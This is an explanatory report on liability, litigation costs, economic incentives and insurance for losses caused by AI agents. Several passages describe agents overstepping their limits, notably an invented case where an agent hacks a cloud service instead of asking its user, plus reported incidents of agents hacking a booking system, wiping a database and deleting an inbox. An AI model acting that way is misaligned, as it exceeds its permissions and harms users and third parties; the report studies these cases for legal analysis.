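The victim still has to show that someone was careless. IMDA's group tested this on an invented case in which a user, Alice, tells her personal assistant agent to sign up for a popular class at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. This disrupts the service and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. Its written reasoning shows that it considered asking her but expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

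The group saw that the model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably, and that the company that sold the agent could have tested it for illegal behaviour. But every party might still have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims would get nothing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar case, in which an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a sold-out fitness class, bumping someone else out.

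Courts also generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In an example from IMDA's paper, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent will lose people money. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that published incidents have put deployers on notice that agents take unauthorised and irreversible actions, so unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. This seems right for deployers and developers, but many ordinary users have never read about such incidents.

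Yao points out that foreseeability doesn't determine how to split the blame. Agents' logs should help, since they record the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always reflect why it acted. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how an AI system works internally, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. By the same logic, a court could infer that something was wrong with an agent that paid ten times the invoiced amount. A losing trade is much weaker evidence of fault, because careful traders lose money too.

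The UK taskforce was fairly optimistic about proof. Where several careless parties contributed to one harm, it saw no reason in principle why a victim couldn't succeed by showing that each made a material contribution. It gave mixed indications on who owes a duty when an agent can shop, trade and send messages for anyone, because such an agent is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed when customers put them to unforeseeable or poorly tested uses, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But the more a system does without human input, the likelier its developer is to be liable, as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports.

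Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly to blame. Yao notes that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. The law also gives victims no new right to recover lost money.

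A public lawsuit may clarify what reasonable care requires. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Product liability and the new EU rules

Product liability is strict, meaning the victim must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. US courts have usually treated software as a service, which puts it outside these rules, though Haykel notes that this may be changing. The change would have a limited effect on financial losses, because US courts generally leave a buyer who has lost only money through a defective product to sue under the contract. Similarly, strict liability in English law typically covers software only when it is built into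 a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing this.

The EU has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI systems, as a product. The revised directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Companies that sell an agent under their own brand are liable for its defects even if they weren't at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive also removes the €500 threshold for property claims and the cap on a maker's total liability, according to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*.

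But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 of the text, published as the Council of the EU's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. According to the preamble, pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability.

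Someone whose agent deleted their family photos could therefore claim the cost of recovering them, but the rental businesses that lost records when a coding agent wiped PocketOS's database could not. The victims in the three test cases could not claim either, because the $900 purchase, the $180,000 shipment and the $40 million of bad trades involve no injury, property damage or lost data.

National law may still help victims. French courts award damages for pure economic loss fairly freely, while German negligence law mostly excludes them. Two people who lose the same sum through the same agent could get different results in the two countries.

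### Victims who share the blame

A victim who proves negligence can still lose some or all of the award for having been careless too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 loss for which a jury finds the victim 1% at fault. In states that reduce damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, such as California and New York, the victim can recover $99,000. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which still apply the old rule of contributory negligence, the victim generally gets nothing. Most other states reduce the award in proportion but give nothing to a victim whose share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

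These rules could be harsh on people who deal with agents. A jury could easily find the supplier in Case 2 at least 1% to blame for shipping $180,000 of goods without checking its bank account. Users might be partly at fault for sharing a password or failing to set a spending limit. Contract claims are safer in this respect, because US courts don't usually reduce contract damages for the victim's carelessness.

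Another rule determines what happens when one of several defendants can't pay. Suppose a jury finds the supplier 10% at fault, the bankrupt firm 80% and the developer 10%. Under proportionate liability, the developer owes only its own share, $18,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $162,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover the firm's share in the bankruptcy. Under either rule, the supplier would still have to overcome the bar on recovering for pure economic loss.

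In the experiment, 199 US adults recruited online acted as jurors. Each judged two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a data loss. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and had them divide it again. In a final round, the researchers explained the rules for converting fault into payments, and a live calculator showed what each party would pay or receive. Two-thirds of participants, chosen at random, learned a rule with a cutoff, and the others learned only proportional rules.

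Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of them, giving 97 such answers. In 71 of those answers (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both in the second round, when the AI was removed. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. On a $100,000 loss under a proportional rule, the victim would recover $75,000 under the second split, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share.

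The 73% figure overstates the problem. It includes people who scaled up everyone's share proportionally, and it rests on the assumption that the deployer should bear all the AI's fault, even though the researchers designed two scenarios in which the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Measured against proportional scaling, people shifted fault to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%), which is still a lot. In Case 1 the user is also the victim, so any fault shifted to either role reduces the same person's award.

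Participants rarely changed their findings to get around a cutoff. After learning a rule with a cutoff, they moved across it in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the group that had not learned the rule. One participant lowered the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated the same explanation. Real jurors deliberate together and hear evidence for days, so the experiment is better evidence of first instincts than of verdicts.

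Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This rule would help victims when a careless user has no money and a careless deployer does. It would not help when the jury shifts the AI's share only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the 97 answers. They acknowledge that the rule could slow down small companies, which might have to pay for other people's carelessness.

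### Proposed reforms

Strict liability for AI agents would spare victims from having to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to adopt it on their own if they see AI as socially useful. IMDA's group was divided on the idea. Supporters wanted to keep victims out of the dispute over who was at fault, perhaps by making one company pay first and then recover contributions from the others. Opponents feared open-ended liability, moral hazard among users and a rule that treats careful and careless developers alike. Some supporters replied that a company that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable has accepted the risk.

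The group's possible compromises included capping the amount, covering only high-risk uses and protecting only consumers. A cap would best answer the objection about open-ended liability. Protecting only consumers would leave out the supplier in Case 2, who never chose to deal with an agent.

In the US, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, and its definition of harm includes financial injury, which most product liability law leaves out. Critics argue that the liability would burden small developers most. Congress has not passed the act.

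Lawmakers could instead keep the requirement of fault but make it easier to prove. The European Commission proposed this in its AI Liability Directive of 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused the AI's output. It would have applied to any losses that national law already compensated, so it could have helped some victims who lost only money. Industry groups objected that it duplicated other rules. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

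Incidents involving AI agents have revived the idea of new liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president were split on such rules in October. A Green member argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison works better for physical harm, which the revised Product Liability Directive already covers, than for lost money.

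Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then have gained legal protection in suits over personal injury or property damage. Supporters hoped the bill would reward safety work before anyone got hurt. Critics objected that developers could choose a lenient certifier. The bill stalled in the state senate in 2025. It would have changed little for financial losses because it focused on injury and property.

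The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, applies more directly to financial losses. It would shield developers from suits over errors that occur when professionals, including financial advisers, use AI to serve clients. In exchange, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A client could still sue the adviser, who often has insurance, so the bill would mainly move the loss from the developer to a professional who can't inspect the model. Congress has not passed this bill either.

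### What a lawsuit costs

Most victims of small losses will never benefit from these doctrines, because suing costs too much. In *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (2013), Paula Hannaford-Agor and Nicole Waters of the non-profit National Center for State Courts used trial lawyers' estimates of the hours involved to calculate a median cost of about $91,000 to take a contract case through trial, and $122,000 for professional malpractice. Prices have risen by roughly 40% since. A case about an AI agent would probably be closer in cost to a malpractice case, since both need expert witnesses.

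At those prices, trying to recover the $180,000 could cost the supplier in Case 2 most of that amount. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Most cases settle before trial, which costs less, but a defendant that knows what a trial would cost the victim can offer a smaller settlement.

Lawsuits are also slow. In federal court, the median time from filing a civil case to trial is around three years, according to the courts' statistics. Moffatt's case took about 15 months from the chatbot's advice to the decision, even though he used an online tribunal designed for people without lawyers.

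Small claims courts are the closest US equivalent. In California, an individual can claim up to $12,500 for a filing fee of at most $75. The user in Case 1 could afford this, but would still need a legal claim against the merchant or the developer.

The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform estimated in 2022 that 53 cents of every dollar spent on the US tort system reaches claimants. The rest goes to lawyers, insurers' overheads and other costs. The Chamber represents businesses and campaigns to limit lawsuits, so it has an interest in a low figure.

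Class actions spread the cost of suing over many victims, which suits Case 3. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Vanderbilt law professor, studied all 688 class action settlements that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. Where judges set the lawyers' share as a percentage, it was typically about 25%, and the average case took a little over three years. If the developer in Case 3 paid its entire $10 million into a settlement, the lawyers would take about $2.5 million, leaving $375 for each user who had lost $2,000. That assumes the developer's terms do not ban class actions and it still has the $10 million three years later.

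## How do liability rules change what developers and deployers do?

Liability rules can prevent losses as well as shift them, because a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much to develop the standard model of this effect. The model adds the money or effort spent on care, x, to the expected loss, p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of a loss at that level of care and L is the size of the loss. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)L. This usually leaves some losses, because beyond a certain point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

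Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of losing its user $4,000, which is an expected loss of $80 a year. For $30 a year per user, the developer could add a safeguard, such as a separate program that checks each payment against the user's instructions. This would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $20. The total cost would then be $50 a year, so society would be $30 better off.

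A developer that bears none of the loss saves $30 by leaving the safeguard out, unless customers will pay extra for a safer agent. Under strict liability the developer pays for every loss. It installs the safeguard because it expects to pay $50 with it, including the cost of the safeguard, and $80 without it. Under negligence it also installs the safeguard, provided that courts count it as part of reasonable care, because it then pays $30 and owes nothing for the losses that still occur, rather than an expected $80.

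The remaining $20 falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victim under negligence. Negligence also requires a court to know more. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, but a court applying negligence also has to work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out precautions that a court can't observe. A court could check whether a developer had installed a safeguard, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer had tested an update thoroughly enough. Conversely, a developer that can't predict how a court will judge it may take more care than is worthwhile.

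### When the developer pays only part of the loss

Now suppose the developer can pay only $1,000 of the $4,000. Its expected cost is $20 without the safeguard (2% of $1,000) and $35 with it ($30 plus 0.5% of $1,000). It leaves out the safeguard, even though the safeguard would still save society $30.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally analyses how liability affects people who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and so takes too little care and is too willing to engage in risky activities. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

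Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence, because taking proper care removes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Under negligence, a developer that could pay $1,800 would install the safeguard, because it costs $30 and avoids an expected liability of $36. Under strict liability it would not, because the safeguard and the remaining expected liability total $39, compared with $36 without the safeguard. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a response to this analysis, finds that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care costs money and not just effort. One reason is that money a company has already spent on care is no longer available to pay damages. In this example, though, that changes the developer's costs by only 15 cents.

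A rich developer behaves the same way if it doesn't expect to pay for most losses. If only one victim in ten makes a claim, the developer's expected payment without the safeguard is $8, which is less than the safeguard's $30 price. A subscriber's contract might also cap the developer's liability at $240, which would reduce the expected payment to $4.80. Under strict liability, the safeguard in this example is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay more than half of its users' losses.

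Shavell's survey has a starker example of the same problem. An accident causing $100 of harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so nobody sues, the injurer takes no care, and each accident costs society $100. If the injurer expected victims to sue anyway, the total expected cost would be $4, including the occasional lawsuit. Victims weigh the cost of suing against what they would recover, and have no reason to consider the accidents that the threat of a lawsuit would prevent. This is a serious weakness of liability for losses like the unwanted $900 purchase in Case 1.

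*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that businesses that deploy AI check its work less when they bear a smaller share of the harm it causes, and not at all when they bear none. They would check too little even if they bore most of the harm, because much of what they learn about using AI safely also benefits other companies.

The judgment-proof problem is much worse for correlated losses. Suppose the developer in Case 3, which has 20,000 users and $10 million, could install the $30 safeguard for all of them for $600,000 a year. If losses strike users one at a time, about 400 users a year lose $4,000 each. The developer can afford to pay them $1.6 million, and the safeguard would cut that to $400,000, so it installs the safeguard. Now suppose instead that there is a 2% chance each year of a faulty update that costs every user $4,000 at once. Each user faces the same risk as before,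 but the total loss would be $80 million, and the developer can lose only its $10 million. Its expected cost without the safeguard is $200,000 a year, so it doesn't spend $600,000 to prevent the loss.

Unfortunately, strict liability has a practical advantage for these same rare, shared losses. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) describes a failure that causes €1 million of harm. The company should have kept the probability of failure at 1% but let it rise to 5%. Four-fifths of the risk was therefore the company's fault, and a fault-based rule would award €800,000. To calculate that award, the court would have to know both probabilities, which are hard to estimate after a single failure. Under strict liability, it would award the full €1 million without needing either. But if the developer in Case 3 has only $10 million, awarding the users $40 million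 won't make it any more careful than awarding them $10 million would.

Shavell's remedies include regulating safety directly and extending liability to people or companies that have more money and some control over the risk. The government could also require a minimum level of assets, but this would keep out some companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause. For example, a chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of $2 million. A $2 million requirement would exclude owners willing to pay the $100,000 but without $2 million in assets. Asset requirements would exclude many startups that sell agents in the same way. Compulsory insurance excludes fewer companies. It improves care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful when they can't (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory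 liability insurance*).

### Why users need a reason to be careful too

Suppose the user could set a spending limit on the agent. Setting it takes $5 worth of effort and halves the $20 of expected loss that remains after the developer installs the safeguard, so the total cost falls from $50 to $45. Assume the limit prevents only losses that the safeguard would miss, so it saves $10 with or without the safeguard.

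Under strict liability the user has no reason to set the limit, because the developer refunds every loss. Economists call this double moral hazard, because the user's care matters as well as the developer's. One solution is to excuse the developer from liability when the user was careless. A user who skips the limit then bears an expected loss of $20 to avoid $5 of trouble, so the user sets it. A negligence rule also works, because a developer that has installed the safeguard owes nothing and the user bears any remaining losses.

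The table shows yearly costs for a developer that can pay in full.

| Rule | Safeguard installed? | Spending limit set? | Developer's cost | User's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $0 | $75 | $75 |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Strict liability, unless the user was careless | Yes | Yes | $40 | $5 | $45 |

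Splitting every loss in fixed shares doesn't solve the problem, because the developer and the user would each have to bear more than half. With a smaller share, the safeguard isn't worth $30 to the developer, and the limit isn't worth $5 of trouble to the user. The payment has to depend on whether each of them was careful, and someone has to find that out.

It is easy to verify that a user set a spending limit, which leaves a record, but much harder to verify vaguer kinds of care, such as reading what the agent proposes before approving it. Someone also has to decide which precautions are reasonable to expect. If courts expected users to supervise every payment, users would bear most losses and lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

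In this example, strict liability without any defence costs society $5 more than the best outcome, while no liability costs $30 more. The gap depends on the numbers chosen, but a developer's precautions usually protect every user, whereas a user's spending limit protects only that user. Leaving developers without a reason to take care is therefore probably worse than leaving users without one.

### How many agents people use

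Liability also affects how much people use a risky product. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that strict liability can lead companies to choose the right amount of both care and risky activity, whereas negligence leads to too much of the activity even when everyone is careful.

Suppose a business would gain $40 a year from an agent that sometimes loses other people money, and the developer has installed the safeguard. Under negligence, the agent's price includes the $30 for the safeguard, so the business buys the agent. But strangers bear another $20 of expected loss, which brings the total cost to $50, more than the business gains. Under strict liability, the price would include the full $50, and the business would not buy the agent.

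Liability has a different effect when the people who lose money are the developer's own customers. According to Shavell's survey, customers who know how risky each company's product is will demand a discount for the risk, so companies will take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, no single company can charge more for being careful, so liability is necessary to induce proper care. If customers underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product under negligence, and only strict liability leads to both proper care and the right level of purchases. These customers will also turn down a warranty that would cover their losses, because the extra price looks too high.

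Most users of agents probably belong in or near the last group, since they have little idea how often an agent makes mistakes. This strengthens the case for strict liability towards users and weakens the argument that users who wanted protection would pay for it.

Strict liability can also reduce the use of AI agents too much. Buiten and colleagues point out that a company that pays for all the harm from an AI system doesn't receive all of its benefits, because some go to other people. And if companies had to pay for every mistake an agent made but only for careless mistakes by their staff, some would keep a person on a task that an agent does with fewer errors.

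### Choosing among several companies

When several parties could prevent a loss, a common approach is to place it on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in 1970. Shavell notes that it assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. When both need to take care, placing the loss on only one gives the other no reason to do so.

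When an AI agent makes a mistake, the party that could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost depends on the kind of mistake. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents' access to online platforms, suggests making the agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permission or continues after the user withdraws it. The platform would be responsible for carelessness in its basic login security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. This division fits the facts of most incidents, though the paper's economic model doesn't prove it is the best one. Judged against this division, Wells Fargo's terms put too much on the customer, who bears the loss even when an attacker has manipulated the agent.

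Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* argues that the developer or the adviser may well be the cheapest avoider when financial AI gives negligent advice or fails to carry out a task properly, and favours strict liability for failures of execution. The distinction between advice and execution is useful for trading agents. An agent that sells 1,000 shares after the user told it to sell 100 has made an execution error, which is easy to identify from the records. An agent that buys a share that later falls may have made no error. The faulty update in Case 3 is harder to classify, because the agents may have correctly executed bad decisions.

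Dividing responsibility equally among companies may leave none of them with enough reason to prevent a loss. If a model developer, an agent company and a deployer each bear a third of the loss, a $30 safeguard that prevents $60 in losses saves each of them only $20, so none of them buys it alone. Buiten and colleagues show that this can happen even under strict liability when either of two companies could prevent the loss and a court can't tell which should have.

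Giving companies enough reason to take care is harder still when a precaution works only if both companies do their part, as with the sensors and software of a self-driving car. Each may hold back because it doubts that the other will take care. Buiten and colleagues consider a case in which care by both companies reduces the chance of €1 million of harm from 5% to 3%. Making each company pay 40% of the harm, or €400,000, after an accident would give both enough reason to take care. But the court would again need to know the probabilities.

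*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing law leaves too many gaps in liability. A person who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not, which gives the designer little reason to prevent further errors.

### When contracts can move the loss

A mistake in choosing the liable party matters less if the companies can correct it by contract. Suppose the law makes the developer liable, but a safeguard would cost the developer $50 and the deployer only $30. The developer can offer a discount of between $30 and $50 to deployers that install it. Both companies gain if the deployer does the work instead of the developer.

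This requires that the developer can check that the deployer has installed the safeguard, and that the deployer has enough money to cover the losses. In Case 2, a contract that made the small firm responsible for its agent's mistakes would have passed the loss to a company about to go bankrupt. A developer might even prefer such customers, since a firm with no assets gives up little by promising to cover the developer's losses.

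Bargaining works even less well for users, who accept standard terms without negotiating and rarely know what the risk is worth. Third parties can't bargain at all. If neither the developer nor the deployer is liable to the supplier in Case 2, they have no reason to address the supplier's losses in their contract. The law has to make at least one of them liable first, and then they can decide who should bear the cost.

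Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is more favourable to contracts. It notes that the software industry has long used them to allocate risk, and warns that tort lawsuits could end the industry's dynamism. The argument is reasonable for businesses that buy software and can negotiate or shop around. It is weaker for agents, whose mistakes can cost strangers money much more directly than a spreadsheet bug can.

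### Models of developers and deployers

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares liability for developers with liability for operators when an AI system makes things up. In its model, holding operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best rule may change as the technology improves. This suggests shifting liability towards developers as agents take on longer tasks, since a deployer can't usefully watch thousands of payments a day. It would still make sense to hold deployers responsible for what they control, such as how much money an agent can move.

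*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training benefits every firm, but the provider may invest too little because it can't capture the full benefit in its fees. The firms would be willing to pay it to do more if they negotiated together, but they negotiate separately. Competition generally leads the firms themselves to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits.

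In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents and finds similar results. This fits the view that contracts can undo the law's choice of whether the developer or the deployer is liable. But the model has identical firms, fairly small errors and no bankruptcies. Developers' contracts are probably less effective at correcting the law where losses are large or deployers are short of money.

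A similar question is whether weak safety regulation can make AI products less safe, and models disagree. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that it can when the requirement applies only to deployers. The developer knows that deployers will have to meet the requirement, so it can cut its own spending on safety. In their model, suitable requirements for both developers and deployers avoid this and can leave both better off. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect, and attributes the difference partly to how Laufer and colleagues model the costs of safety. Neither model uses data on real companies, so it isn't clear which assumptions are more realistic. It still seems unwise to assume that a developer will spend as much on safety after the law puts the whole burden on someone else.

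*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) considers a doctor who is liable for relying on an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. The doctor may use the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because liability also affects how the company designs the tool. Similarly, making deployers pay for agents' mistakes could lead to better agents or just fewer deployers, depending on how developers respond.

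*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds that the best liability rule depends on what the records can prove, and that developers can design their systems with those records in mind. The developer of a payment agent usually decides what its logs contain. Under a negligence rule, the developer might log every warning shown to the user but little about why the agent ignored an instruction. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying what the logs must include.

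Models that agree both sides need a reason to take care still support different rules. *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) finds that strict liability for the AI's producer combined with fault-based liability for its user leads to efficient care. It also finds that making the doctor alone fully liable can work equally well. A hospital's doctors are trained and insured, so the second result probably doesn't apply to someone who asks an agent to do their shopping.

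### Evidence from other industries

There is good evidence that liability changes behaviour, though not always for the better. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) examined the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order treatment that did little good.

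Car accidents account for about half of US tort litigation, according to Shavell's survey, but lawsuits may do little to make people drive more safely, because drivers already fear injury and prosecution. Studies of no-fault motor insurance, which limits drivers' right to sue, test this more directly. A developer whose agent loses someone else's money faces no physical danger, so liability can do more to change the developer's behavior. Reputation also matters, but mainly for mistakes that become public.

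The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reviews two large studies that found more liability went with more innovation on average. One found that large US companies that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also tended to spend more on research. The other found that patenting of medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less use for devices that prevent injuries. The first finding is only a correlation, but neither study supports the common claim that liability generally holds back new technology.

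Galasso and Luo then examine how liability affected companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, the much richer company that had supplied the polymer, and makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Other suppliers became afraid to sell materials to any implant maker, and many stopped.

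Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. After that, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by US firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so it is unlikely that patients had lost interest in implants. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall, since implants were a small part of their business.

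Congress exempted suppliers from liability in 1998 if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they didn't subtract the value of any injuries that the caution prevented, so the net cost could be lower.

Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found a narrower effect. Medical device companies, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Together, the studies suggest that liability harms innovation most when it leads a supplier that others depend on to leave the market.

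Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because a few large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones, harms are hard to predict, and startups often go bankrupt when they face claims. A model developer that feared suits like the supplier's in Case 2 could forbid its business customers to use its models for payments or trading. It would be less likely to withdraw its own agents, which earn it money directly, so the startups that compete with those agents might suffer most.

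The effect may be weaker for AI agents than it was in the implant market. An agent can lose only the money it can reach, whereas a jury can award almost any sum for a disfigured jaw. Suppliers in the implant market also faced a sudden wave of lawsuits with no clear limit, while a cap on liability would let a model developer price the risk in advance.

The exemption that revived implants would suit AI poorly, however. DuPont sold a standard material and left implant makers to test their devices for safety. A model developer can train its model to follow instructions more reliably and resist hijacking, which protects the users of every agent built on it. Exempting developers would remove much of their reason to do this training, which few deployers could do themselves.

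## Will insurers and industry pools cover the losses?

Insurers already cover some agents' mistakes, but they sell this cover almost entirely to businesses and rarely promise more than $50 million. Other insurers are removing AI cover from the standard policies businesses already hold. Neither group is ready for a faulty update that hits thousands of customers at once, so several proposals rely on industry pools, with government backing for the largest losses.

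Insurance matters to victims because it can pay when the company at fault can't. In Case 2, a firm's agent falsely confirmed a payment, its supplier shipped $180,000 of goods, and the firm went bankrupt. US liability policies normally still pay valid claims after the policyholder goes bankrupt. The supplier would have to show that the firm was liable and that the policy covered the agent's mistake. It could still go unpaid if the firm had stopped paying its premiums as its money ran out.

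### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for judging whether insurers can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) condenses them to six. Losses should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate their frequency and size. Losses should strike customers independently, and the worst case should have a limit. Customers must be willing to pay the premium, and they shouldn't cause losses on purpose or become less careful once insured.

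Insurance depends mainly on losses being independent. The agent in the previous section has a 2% chance each year of losing its user $4,000, an average loss of $80 a year. If 20,000 such users have independent losses, collecting $92 a year from each would cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. Each user pays a predictable bill instead of facing a small chance of losing $4,000.

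Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong purchase, are probably independent enough for insurers to pool. Their frequency and cost are harder to estimate. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any AI policy, and two of the main sellers, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had been offering them for less than two years. Agents also change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

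Losses also vary widely in size. Payments by AI agents have ranged from $31 for groceries to a gift of crypto tokens worth at least $250,000. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives a wider range, from the C$812 that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range overstates the problem for insurers, who could price copyright claims separately from chatbots' mistakes.

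An agent's log ought to make up for some of the missing history. But Li warns in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, which takes an actuary's view, that the audit trail is thin and that an agent given the same task twice may act differently. When an agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. An insurer handling such a claim can't simply rerun the task to see whether the agent or its user was at fault.

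Insurers also know much less than their customers do about how those customers use AI. In mid-2025, the trade association for the Lloyd's of London insurance market surveyed 144 market participants and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. The information gap between insurers and customers leads to adverse selection, in which the companies with the riskiest agents are the most eager to buy insurance. If an insurer charges everyone the same price, careful companies leave and the price rises for the rest.

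### Exclusions in standard policies

Most US business policies date from before AI agents and don't mention AI. Insurers call the resulting cover "silent AI". Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports a July 2026 study by AIUC which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in such policies. AIUC sells dedicated AI policies, so it gains if businesses worry about their existing ones. Silence can work in a business's favor, because US courts tend to read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, though the business may have to go to court to benefit.

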